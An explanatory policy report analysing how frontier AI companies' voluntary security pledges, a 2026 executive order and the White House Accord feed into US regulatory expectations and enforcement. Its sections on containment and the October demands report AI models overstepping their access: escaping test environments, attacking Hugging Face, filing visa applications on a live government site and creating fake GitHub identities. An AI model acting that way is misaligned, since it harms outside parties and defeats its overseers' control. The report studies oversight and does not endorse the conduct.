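# How voluntary AI security commitments shape what regulators expect and enforce

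## What voluntary commitments, guidance and enforcement are

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes without being legally required to. Since 2023, frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, have made many such promises about security, covering who may handle their models, how they test them and what they will do when something goes wrong. Most of these promises predate any statute on the subject. Public bodies in the United States and Europe have since begun to treat some of them as a description of how a responsible company behaves, and in some places have written them into law.

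Four public bodies matter most. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, can act against companies whose public statements deceive people. State attorneys general, the chief law officers of the US states, enforce state consumer protection laws and, in a few states, new statutes on frontier AI. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises providers of general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. President Trump created the White House task force on 4 October 2026 as the Super Intelligence Force, using what is now his administration's term for AI. It coordinates federal AI policy and has 120 days to recommend how the government should oversee the technology.

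### Three problems under one name

Companies and officials use "AI security" for three different problems. One is the theft of model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on other machines and try to strip out the safeguards the developer trained into it, and the developer has no way to take the copy back. A developer can protect weights as any firm protects a valuable secret, by giving few people access, requiring several approvals before anyone makes a copy, and limiting how much data can leave the network.

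Containment means keeping a model, under test or in use, from reaching systems it has no authority to reach. It can fail without any outsider taking part. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a model that Anthropic was testing on a practice copy of a US government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form on a live State Department website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications there. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government. The department processed none of the applications and said that its systems had not been compromised. The White House has used the word "alignment" for much the same concern, describing controls "to ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways" (quoted in CNA, *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*).

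The remaining problem is misuse, where a customer, or someone posing as one, asks the model for help breaking into a network. The defences are training the model to refuse, filters that look for attack requests, and checks on who gets the strongest version.

The company's legal position differs in each case. When a spy copies the weights, the company is the victim of a crime, and a regulator who pursues the company has to show that it promised or owed better protection. When a model escapes its test environment, there is no other culprit. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* quotes an interview in which Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and chair of the White House task force, said of products that hack websites, "If your product does that, you are responsible." When someone misuses a model, there is a human attacker to prosecute, and the question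 for the developer is how easy it made the attack. A promise to "secure our models" could refer to any of these cases, so a regulator who wants to hold a company to it must first establish which one the company meant.

### From promise to statute

Lawyers call codes, guidance, pledges and standards soft law. Soft law states expected conduct but carries no legal sanction of its own. Hard law consists of statutes and binding rules that a court or agency can enforce. The table uses invented wording to show one measure, restricting who can copy model weights, in each form.

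| Form | Who writes it | What it might contain | What the company risks by ignoring it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The company | "Only a small group of named staff can copy our weights" | Bad press, and legal trouble if the statement was false |
| Guidance | A public body | A recommendation to keep the list of people with copying rights short | No penalty; the agency may ask why |
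| Technical standard | A standards organisation, usually with industry experts | A control that an auditor can test: two approvals for each copy, and a log of both | Loss of a certificate, or breach of a contract that requires one |
| Code of practice | Industry, a public body, or both | An undertaking by each signatory to limit and log copying | Loss of whatever benefit came with signing |
| Statute | A legislature | A duty to restrict copying, or to publish a plan for doing so and follow it | A fine or a court order |
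| Enforcement action | A regulator or prosecutor, against one company | A demand that this company cut access and prove it by a set date | Heavier penalties, once an order is in place |

An enforcement action applies a general rule to a named firm. It doesn't create a general rule, but other firms in the industry will treat it as one and adjust.

In October 2026, as Hoefer notes, three US agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) issued guidance containing voluntary practices for AI developers to follow when planning for and handling incidents. A developer doesn't break the law just by ignoring them, but officials may still regard the practices as normal and ask why it does something else. The practices would then be a regulatory expectation, which is conduct that a regulator treats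 as normal and asks a firm to explain departing from, whether or not a rule requires it.

Codes of practice vary greatly in importance. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the EU Code), published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that follow it can use it to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and find their own way to show it.

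Political scientists who study treaties use a finer scheme that also works well enough for companies. They grade an agreement on obligation (how firmly it binds), precision (how exactly it specifies the conduct) and delegation (whether a third party has authority to interpret and apply it). Fully hard law scores high on all three, but each can vary independently. The pledge "We take the protection of our weights seriously" scores low on all three. "No copy leaves our servers without the approval of two named officers" is precise but creates no legal duty. Having an outside auditor check the approvals adds a degree of delegation. The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary pledge of September 2026, moved toward delegation on 3 December, when they agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year, according to CNA.

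Making a voluntary commitment more precise and having an auditor check it makes a breach visible, although the commitment still isn't a legal duty. A regulator can do little with a commitment if nobody can tell whether the company kept it.

### Why promises come before rules

Governments rely on companies partly because, in technically complex fields, companies understand the technology better than officials do. *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy* (Héritier and Eckert, 2008), a study of European environmental policy, starts from the observation that politicians increasingly rely on private actors for this reason. An agency that wanted to write a rule on copying model weights today would have to ask frontier developers how they store those weights.

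Soft arrangements are also quicker to put in place than binding rules, which take time to write and which companies can then challenge in court. They are easier to agree on and to revise when the facts change, and they allow a compromise between parties that want different things. Researchers who study treaties credit soft law with the same advantages for states.

Companies also have a motive that sovereign states lack, because a government can impose laws on them. Héritier and Eckert asked whether voluntary agreements need a "shadow of hierarchy", the possibility that government will step in, and found that the threat of legislation prompts industry to regulate itself. A company facing that threat may hope to persuade legislators that a law is unnecessary or, failing that, that the law will copy what the company already does. A firm that has paid for strict access controls has little to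 fear from a statute that requires them, though its rivals may have more.

If the threat of legislation drives companies to volunteer, the American promises look slightly odd. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* reports that Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and that some industry leaders have asked Washington for it. State legislatures, the EU and existing law are plausible sources of the threat. Companies that ask for regulation may also want to shape it, or to bind competitors who have promised less. The evidence from European environmental agreements cannot settle the matter for AI, but it suggests that, if the theory holds, promises should get firmer when legislation looks close and weaker when it looks less likely.

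### Threats in place of rules

Officials who have neither a rule nor the time to write one can still warn companies. Legal scholars have mostly regarded such warnings as an abuse. Wu (2011), in *Agency Threats*, defended them for rapidly changing industries where the facts are unclear and still changing, for example when a technology has just been invented. He thought they were much harder to justify in mature industries.

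*“Agency Threats” and the Rule of Law* (Brito, 2014), a reply that calls Wu's thesis wrong and dangerous, sets out what Wu counts as a threat. Warning letters, official speeches, interpretations of the law and private meetings with companies can all qualify if they give at least some warning of agency action. Mere guidelines and reports do not. Wu argues that the alternatives to such threats are worse. In his view, a formal rule fixes long-lasting law on "poorly developed facts" and risks a long wait for the courts, while doing nothing gives up any public influence during what may be a critical period for the industry.

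The White House task force has issued something close to a threat of this kind. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force's leaders told AI companies in October that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", a warning that also covered late notification and poor repairs. But the task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, and El Cronista found nothing in the early announcements that gave the task force a role in enforcing the Accord. Agencies with their own powers would probably have to back up the warning. The FTC is the obvious candidate because its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is one of the task force's leaders.

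Wu and Brito draw opposite lessons from the same case. In 2004 Michael Powell, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), gave a speech telling internet providers to respect four "Internet Freedoms", including users' right to reach the applications of their choice. No rule required this. The FCC then investigated Madison River Communications, a small telephone company that had allegedly blocked internet calls. It closed the investigation in 2005 with a consent decree (a settlement with binding terms), under which Madison River paid $15,000 and admitted no wrongdoing.

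The FCC next put the principles into a policy statement, and in 2008 it found that Comcast, a much larger company, had violated it. Comcast challenged the order in court, and in 2010 a federal appeals court threw it out, holding that the agency had no jurisdiction over Comcast's internet service.

Brito mainly objects that Wu offers a false choice, since an agency short of facts can open an inquiry, hold workshops, send staff to investigate, or begin a rulemaking and drop it later. He also objects that when officials rely on threats, no predictable procedure constrains them. He is right about the false choice. The task force is itself gathering facts through a report on AI risk it commissioned from the President's science advisers and a system it is building for labs to report incidents. Still, inquiries take time, and companies will want to know in the meantime what officials expect of them,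 so Wu's argument holds to that extent. The FCC's record supports a narrower conclusion than either position. An unwritten expectation quickly changed a small company's conduct, but it failed when a company with the means to litigate challenged the agency's authority in court.

### Four routes from promise to force

A voluntary commitment can become a deceptive claim if the company does not keep it. Suppose a developer states on its website that twelve people can copy its model weights, and an investigator finds that four hundred can. The FTC or a state attorney general could bring a case without an AI statute, because general consumer protection law already forbids deceptive claims in business. The weakness of this route is that a company can protect itself by promising less or by making the same promise more vaguely.

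A voluntary commitment can also serve as a benchmark for an existing legal duty. Laws often require reasonable care or adequate protection without defining either, and whoever decides whether a company has met the requirement will look at what leading companies say they do. The EU Code is designed to serve as such a benchmark. In the United States, Clayton has argued that existing consumer-protection and product-liability laws can address harms from AI, according to Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If courts agree, a benchmark could apply even to companies that made no commitments, because a claimant can ask why a developer lacked a safeguard that its competitors had publicly adopted.

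Codification, in which a legislature or agency writes the voluntary practice into a statute or binding rule, is the most direct route. Powell's four freedoms moved partway toward codification. In 2006 the law professor Lawrence Lessig urged a Senate committee to make them part of the FCC's basic law, which Brito takes as an admission that they were not already law. In 2010 the FCC adopted rules of similar effect after a formal process with public comment, and Verizon then challenged its authority to make those as well. Writing a practice into a formal rule does little if the body that writes it lacks the power to bind anyone.

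Finally, a promise can help regulators choose whom to investigate. An agency with limited staff has to set enforcement priorities, meaning which firms and conduct to examine first. If a company has promised to log every copy of its weights, investigators know which records should exist. If the company cannot produce them, investigators have a reason to look further, even before anyone has identified a broken law.

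The FTC's treatment of "bamboo" clothing shows how a regulator can use a few cases to put pressure on many other companies. In August 2009 the agency acted against four manufacturers it accused of passing off rayon as bamboo. The following January it wrote to 78 retailers, threatening action if they sold mislabelled clothes. Brito points out that nothing in the letter showed the agency had evidence against the recipients.

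A second task force, inside the Department of Justice, has a formal role in such choices for AI. The department announced it on 5 November 2026. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists its duties, which include recommending enforcement priorities and developing guidance on how to evaluate companies' compliance measures. The list does not mention the Accord. For now, prosecutors decide whether a company's promises affect its priority for enforcement.

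## What frontier AI companies have promised on security

Frontier developers' main joint promises on security come from four texts: commitments that companies made at the White House in July 2023, a similar set from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, a framework that the US government wrote under an executive order of June 2026, and the Accord. (The EU Code is a different case, because a statute stands behind it.)

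Five questions help show how much a regulator could do with each promise: does it name a specific act, does it set a date, who verifies that the act was done, does anyone publish the result, and what happens if the company breaks the promise?

### The White House commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden brought seven companies to the White House: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. They made eight commitments, effective immediately, according to the fact sheet in AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023). Three are mainly about security. The companies promised to test their systems before release, partly with independent experts, for dangers that include cyber and biological attacks. They also promised to invest in protecting unreleased model weights from hackers and insiders, and to help outsiders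 find and report vulnerabilities in their systems.

The longer text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), is firmer about weights. A company has to limit access to people whose jobs require it, store and handle the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", and run a programme to detect insider threats that matches the protection it gives its most valuable trade secrets. The access limit is probably the easiest of these to check, because an investigator could compare the list of people who have access with the jobs they do. The comparison with trade secrets is also useful because it lets an investigator ask why a search company guards its weights less carefully than its ranking code, but it sets no fixed level of security, so a company that protects everything badly would still pass.

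The promise on testing has a larger gap. It covers red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, and Davis Wright Tremaine's *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023) lists misuse and national security among the areas to test. But as GovAI's *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* points out, the commitments don't explain how the results should affect the decision to release a model. A company could therefore release a model despite alarming results and still keep its promise. The commitments also don't require senior staff to see the results before release, and outside experts might test an early version that the company then changes.

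Eight more companies made the same commitments on testing and model weights in September 2023, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023).

### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

Sixteen companies from several parts of the world signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul summit, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) shows that others had joined by February 2025. Much of the security content uses nearly the same words as in 2023, including the passages in which signatories affirm red teaming, safeguards for unreleased weights, protection against insiders and rewards for outsiders who report problems (AGORA, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

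Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that each company would publish a safety framework, setting out how it would manage severe risks, before the next AI summit, in France. This promise was new. Anyone could check whether a company had met the deadline, but not as easily whether its framework was any good. The signatories could also change their approach as the science developed, provided they explained the change publicly, so a company can weaken its framework without breaking the Seoul commitments. Still, a published framework gives a regulator the company's own account of its security measures, which the 2023 commitments didn't guarantee.

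### The executive order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, sets up a government offer that developers can accept or decline. It contains no promises by companies. The order gave officials 60 days to prepare two things.

Under a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations, the director of the National Security Agency would designate any model above a set threshold a "covered frontier model". Under a separate voluntary framework, written with developers, a developer could ask whether a model in development met the threshold. If it did, the developer could give the government access for up to 30 days, under rules on confidentiality, security and intellectual property. The developer could then work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early, partly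 to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to the other trusted partners, not from its public launch. If a developer gave those partners a model six weeks before the public launch, government access could begin about ten weeks before the launch. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* describes a review before release to the public, and press reports often shorten it in the same way, so the 30 days are easy to misread.

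The order also rules out using this section to create a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Some officials had earlier compared the planned scheme to an "FDA for AI", after the agency that approves medicines, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* reports that both the May draft and the final order excluded that approach. Taft reports that the draft allowed a longer review period of 90 days, and that the White House postponed a signing ceremony in May over concerns about American competitiveness.

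The clause limits what officials can do under the order, but it doesn't stop Congress from passing a licensing law. *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a client note from the law firm Skadden, suggested that the framework could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight. It advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should allow for the 30 days. If enough developers follow this advice, regulators could come to expect the voluntary review.

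### A finished framework that nobody published

The 60-day deadline was 1 August. A White House official said on 3 August that the framework was complete, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), and staff briefed companies on it the next day. The government therefore finished the framework on time but chose not to publish it. The order does not require publication, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden as concerns about* (2026), and it seems not to have been released since.

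It is harder to establish who takes part, because there is no public list of participants. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among the companies at the briefing and reports that those present "agreed" to the arrangement. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. It is unclear what a company did to agree, or whether any has since submitted a model under the framework.

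The available details of the framework come from unnamed sources. According to Nolan, it covers closed models (those whose weights the developer keeps to itself) that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present a national security risk, although one source said neither of those terms had a clear definition. Companies should submit models that are as close to launch as possible. During the review, the model stays in a high-security environment with detailed access logs, and the company's own employees face limits on using it. If the report of those limits is right, the framework covers how a company uses its own unreleased model, which the earlier promises did not.

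Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, appear to fall outside the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers and describes a coalition of left and right that wants the text published. Companies that missed the briefing "could face a complicated choice about whether to opt in", according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, complained that outsiders would not learn the evaluation criteria or the names of the trusted partners. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market group, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime" despite its clause against licensing.

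The secrecy also makes the framework a poor basis for outside enforcement. Customers can't rely on a promise they have never seen, and a state attorney general can't compare a company's conduct with it. Only the officials who run the reviews can make that comparison, and their findings may stay private too. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that administration officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing unit to pause public reports on the models it reviews while the government implements the order.

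### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord is a public, one-page document that Trump signed with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), a report by the conservative news site The Western Journal, reproduces most of it.

The commitment has four layers. Each company is to have "robust internal controls" that monitor its models during training and deployment, especially for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking or entering technical systems "in unintended ways". An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes any faults. An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls. An independent committee of the board oversees the arrangement, receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes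 sure the company deals with what they find. The companies also agreed to meet and develop common standards.

The signatories write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and add that they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them. National Law Review stresses how much the text leaves undefined, including who counts as an independent auditor, what the auditor should test, and what the board committee must do about a serious finding. The text also doesn't require anyone to publish an audit report.

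Sanger (2026) also reports a commitment to embed outside experts in the development process with the power to blow the whistle. The published wording of the four layers does not include this commitment. It calls for an external auditor or evaluator, who would not need to be embedded. Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei had argued for embedded experts earlier that month, which may explain the confusion.

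Since 2023, the focus of the promises has shifted from the theft of model weights to containment. The earlier texts didn't directly address containment, and none of the Accord's four layers mentions weights, so a regulator worried about theft would still have to rely on the older promises. The signatories also differ. Microsoft and Amazon made the 2023 commitments but didn't sign the Accord, although Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder both attended the White House meeting, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

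### The promises against the five questions

The table applies the five questions to the wording of each promise, leaving aside how well any company has kept it.

| Promise | Specific act? | Date? | Who verifies? | Result published? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: protect unreleased weights | Partly: access only for staff who need it | Immediate | Nobody named | No | Nothing stated |
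| 2023: test before release, partly with outside experts | Partly: no method or pass mark | Before each release | Nobody checks that the tests took place | Partly: companies report on security risks | Nothing stated |
| 2023: help outsiders report vulnerabilities | Partly: no form of reporting system specified | Immediate | Nobody named, though outsiders can try it | No | Nothing stated |
| 2024: publish a safety framework | Yes | Before the summit in France | Anyone can look for it | Yes | Nothing stated |
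| 2024: protect weights, guard against insiders | No: "invest in" safeguards | None | Nobody named | No | Nothing stated |
| 2026 order: give the government early access | Yes, for models the NSA designates | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners | Government officials | No | Nothing in the order; the framework is secret |
| Accord: robust internal controls | No | None in the text | Internal team and external auditor | Not required | No penalty; the board committee oversees repairs |
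| Accord: internal team, external auditor, board committee | Partly: a company either has them or doesn't | None in the text | Nobody checks that they are independent | Not required | Nothing stated |

The signatories agreed to dates for the Accord in December 2026, which partly fills the gap in its date column. As the last column shows, none of the texts attaches a penalty to a breach, so any penalty would have to come from other law.

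### Rewriting "robust internal controls"

The other layers of the Accord depend on this phrase, because the team, the auditor and the board committee are all there to check the controls. Yet an auditor would struggle to conclude that a company had broken the promise. Even after a model breaks out of a test, the company can answer that its controls were robust and that nobody could have foreseen the failure. A lack of breakouts doesn't prove that the controls are robust either, since the company may have been lucky.

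Take just the part about models getting into outside systems. "Robust" has to give way to something that an engineer either did or didn't do, such as cutting the test environment off from the internet. A first attempt, with invented details, might read:

> From 1 March 2027, no model that we test can connect to the internet, except to addresses that two named security officers have approved in writing.

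An auditor can ask for the list of approved addresses and try to connect from inside the test environment to an address that isn't on it; if the connection succeeds, the claim is false.

A real incident exposes a hole in this draft. In August 2026, Nolan reports, Meta disclosed that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a security test. Irregular, an outside firm, had misconfigured the test and given the model internet access by mistake. Under the draft Meta could argue that "we" had not run the test. The claim also has no answer to the remaining questions about checking, publication and consequences. A second attempt deals with these:

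> From 1 March 2027, no model that we or our contractors test can connect to the internet, except to addresses that two named security officers have approved in writing. If a model reaches any other address, we stop the test within ten minutes. Every quarter an outside auditor tries to break this rule without warning us, and checks the connection logs of tests it picks at random. We publish the number of failures within 30 days. After a failure, we run no further tests in that environment until the auditor confirms the repair.

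An auditor could now find the company in breach because of one unapproved connection, a missing signature, or a test that ran for 25 minutes after the model got out, without having to judge robustness. Companies could fairly object that one badly configured server would make the claim false even if it caused no harm. They might ask for a small allowance for error, and a regulator could reasonably agree if the company published the failures.

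The rewritten claim is more precise, but it covers less than the original. Nolan also describes tests in which the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, deliberately gave two models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards. The institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, including the creation of fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. If a company had approved GitHub's address for a similar test, its model could have created fake identities there and the claim would still have been true. The company would need another claim about what its models may do at approved addresses. Regulators would therefore benefit from asking for several narrow promises as well as the broad one.

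### Two readings of the Accord

The Cato Institute, which had attacked the secret framework in August, called the Accord a "valuable building block" for regulation. In its view, the loose wording is a strength because companies can change their controls as the technology changes and can choose an auditor without waiting for the government to license one. The public promise also gives the Federal Trade Commission something to enforce. After an accident, the audits could help a court distinguish recklessness from a failure to see a risk the whole industry had missed.

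Cato still had doubts. It asked who would decide whether controls were "robust", whether a good audit would protect a company from legal action, and what would happen to a new developer that had never signed. Courts might come to treat the Accord as industry custom and hold everyone to it, but Cato expected that to take time.

AI Central, an opinion newsletter, argues that the Accord asks only for what its signatories already do, and for less than they had publicly demanded. It says every frontier developer already has safety teams, outside evaluations and board oversight. In September Amodei had called for slower development and embedded outside evaluators, while OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. OpenAI had also published a blueprint for a federal framework in June, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines provision by provision. The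 newsletter suspects that the companies most want the Accord's line on codification, because a law copied from the Accord would cost them little, while smaller rivals would have to pay to build the same teams and committees from scratch.

This criticism is basically sound, because a company that already had an outside evaluator and a board committee on safety could sign the Accord in September without changing much. But parts of it are overstated. AI Central writes that the Accord asks for less than "any of them" had demanded, but its examples cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. Sanger writes more cautiously that many of the executives at the lunch, not all, were already taking the steps.

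The promise still has some value, because a company that has publicly promised to keep its auditor will find it more awkward to drop the auditor later. But this works only if outsiders can see what the company is doing, and the Accord doesn't require companies to publish anything. The two readings therefore differ mostly on what officials add. If a statute copied the four layers word for word, AI Central would largely be proved right. If it set standards for auditors and tests, the signatories would also face new costs, and the Accord would have served as the base that Cato hopes for.

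Ben Buchanan, a Johns Hopkins professor who helped write the 2023 pledge and has consulted for Anthropic, thinks the government will have to act again. "We recognised in 2023 that voluntary pledges alone would not be enough," he told Sanger, adding that this was why Biden followed them with an executive order, which Trump later overrode. The July 2023 fact sheet supports his account, since the administration used it to announce, alongside the companies' promises, that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The Accord says only that codifying its steps "may make sense".

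## How US federal officials moved from the Accord to demands and deadlines

The Accord came at the end of a summer in which models under test repeatedly reached systems their developers had no permission to access. In July, agents (AI models that carry out tasks on their own) from a swarm of up to 1,200 escaped an OpenAI test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. Later inquiries turned up a wide range of online activity that the largest AI companies, including Anthropic, had failed to notice, according to a Wall Street Journal account relayed in Reporter.gr's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic δηλώνει πως «ήρθε η ώρα να πατήσουμε φρένο»*. The Journal also reported that OpenAI agents had caused the GemStuffer security incident in May, and that the researchers who investigated it had not realised the agents were OpenAI's.

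A company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed, and an outside investigator may not be able to tell whose model was responsible. On 8 October, Anthropic told the State Department about its 20 stray visa applications. One was from May and 19 were from August (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*), so the department learned of the first about five months late. It is unclear how much of that delay came before Anthropic discovered the problem.

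### The October demand

The White House task force was five days old when it responded. Its four leaders are Clayton, Ferguson, the Pentagon's research chief Emil Michael, and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. In a statement to Axios on 9 October, they said AI companies had to disclose security incidents involving their models and repair the damage, and described this as a national security obligation rather than a voluntary step. Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, treated the statement as a new requirement. It included no penalty or means of enforcement, according to Aydogan. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, called the move "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over AI developers.

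The demand went beyond the Accord by calling for companies to tell the government about incidents, which none of the Accord's four layers requires. It also covered all AI companies, including those that had never signed anything.

Clayton nevertheless presented the task force's work as a continuation of the Accord. In his interview of 17 October, he said the government had to make sure that the companies' commitments led to action, and that the public wanted to know officials were "requiring frontier labs and other participants" to address harms. He also said that officials had immediately told Anthropic to help the affected organisations patch their systems. But MeriTalk reports that he used the visa case to explain why the task force was considering mandatory reporting. This suggests that reporting had not become a legal duty on 9 October.

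The most plausible reading is that the task force announced a regulatory expectation and described it as an obligation. Other events in October support this. Stan reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October, after issuing the demand, and gave Michael the job of building a system for labs to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). The incident practices that three federal agencies published that month were also voluntary.

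Suppose a company's engineer finds that a test model logged in to a supplier's server, opened one file and logged out. A reporting statute would normally define an incident and specify which office receives the report, the deadline and the fine for missing it. Without those details, the company's lawyers have to guess whether this login counts. A cautious company will report everything, while a less cautious one can say in good faith that it didn't think the rule applied.

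### What officials could use against a company that refused

The October statement had no known penalty, so its force depended on what else the government could do to a company that ignored it. The government's earlier disputes with Anthropic show some of its options.

Officials have the firmest backing when they act under a statute. In June 2026 they reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to withdraw its newly released Mythos and Fable models or face federal licensing restrictions, citing a national security threat but giving no details. This account comes from an unnamed source in an Axios report, relayed by Daily Sabah's *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*. AInauten's *Trump tells "The Axios Show" that Anthropic was a national security threat* describes Commerce Department export controls that restricted access to the company's most advanced models from abroad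 and by foreign nationals inside the United States. A company that defies an export control breaks the law, whether or not it has made any voluntary commitment. But export controls govern who can receive a technology, so they are poorly suited to a company whose only fault was reporting an incident three weeks late.

The same source told Axios that Anthropic had completed testing with the government before the release. If so, cooperating voluntarily gave the company little protection.

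The government can also refuse to buy from a company. In February the Pentagon declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and Trump said the government would blacklist it. The company had refused to lift safeguards on military use of its model, citing concerns about mass domestic surveillance and weapons that fire without human involvement, according to Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026). TechRadar reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over private industry. Anthropic challenged the designation in court as retaliation for protected speech, according to thezvi's AI newsletter, *AI #159*. The dispute shows how hard officials can press a supplier, but it offers little evidence on whether they would do so over an unreported incident. Officials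 also can't use procurement to pressure a developer that doesn't want federal business.

Officials need no legal authority to publicize a company's incidents. Anthropic's report on its incidents, published on 9 October, did not name the systems involved, but a State Department official confirmed that the department's website was one of them. A company can lose customers over such publicity, but one that keeps an incident secret avoids this loss.

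Finally, companies may cooperate because they fear a law. Sources at leading labs said in May that they were working with the White House partly to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). The threat of a law was weak in October, when the president had ruled out federal regulation and his party controlled Congress, but it has become more credible since the November elections.

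A company that ignored the October statement would therefore face no specific fine, but it would risk antagonising officials with other powers, including the chairman of the FTC, which was already investigating the industry. That risk is probably reason enough for a large developer with federal contracts and foreign customers to report, though a small developer with neither has less to lose.

### The December deadlines

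On 3 December the task force met representatives of the six signatories, with SpaceX in place of xAI, and the companies agreed to the dates in the table. The steps and dates come from the White House statement that CNA quotes. The last column covers what someone outside the company could establish.

| Date | Step | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | Little, unless the company describes the team |
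| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name, if the company gives it, and its other business with the company |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | Whether the announcement appeared, and how specific it is |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | Nothing, unless the company publishes them |
| 31 January 2027 | Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance with the Accord | Only whether the company says the meeting took place |

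The wording is firmer for some steps than for others. The signatories "committed to" the minimum standards, but each company said only that it "will aim to" have its board committee meet on time. A company whose committee first meets in March could still say it had aimed for January.

Companies also have to hire an auditor a month before they have to have standards, so the auditor may at first have nothing to audit against. The auditor could help write the standards, but it would then be judging a company by rules it had helped choose. It is also unclear who decides what counts as a minimum. The phrase "minimum internal standards" suggests that each company writes its own, although the Accord promised common ones.

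Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes Semafor, which calls the accord nonbinding but says the meeting "adds heft" to it. Both descriptions are fair. The Accord had no dates, so no signatory could be late before December. After 31 December, a reporter can ask each company to name its auditor, and a refusal would be newsworthy. But neither CNA nor Political Wire mentions a penalty for missing a deadline.

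The task force's timetable may matter more than a formal penalty. Its 120 days end on 1 February 2027 if they began when Trump created it, or on 12 February if they began when it adopted its charter. Clayton and the National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, run its working group on the Accord, so they should know whether the companies met the deadlines just as the task force finishes its recommendations. A missed deadline would be an argument for a binding rule.

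### Bills in Congress

The House bill closest to the Accord predates it. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act in June 2026. The bill includes many of the Accord's principles, such as internal risk management and independent evaluation, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. Unlike the Accord, the bill would also require developers to report AI incidents and let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to the firm's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The bill had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November.

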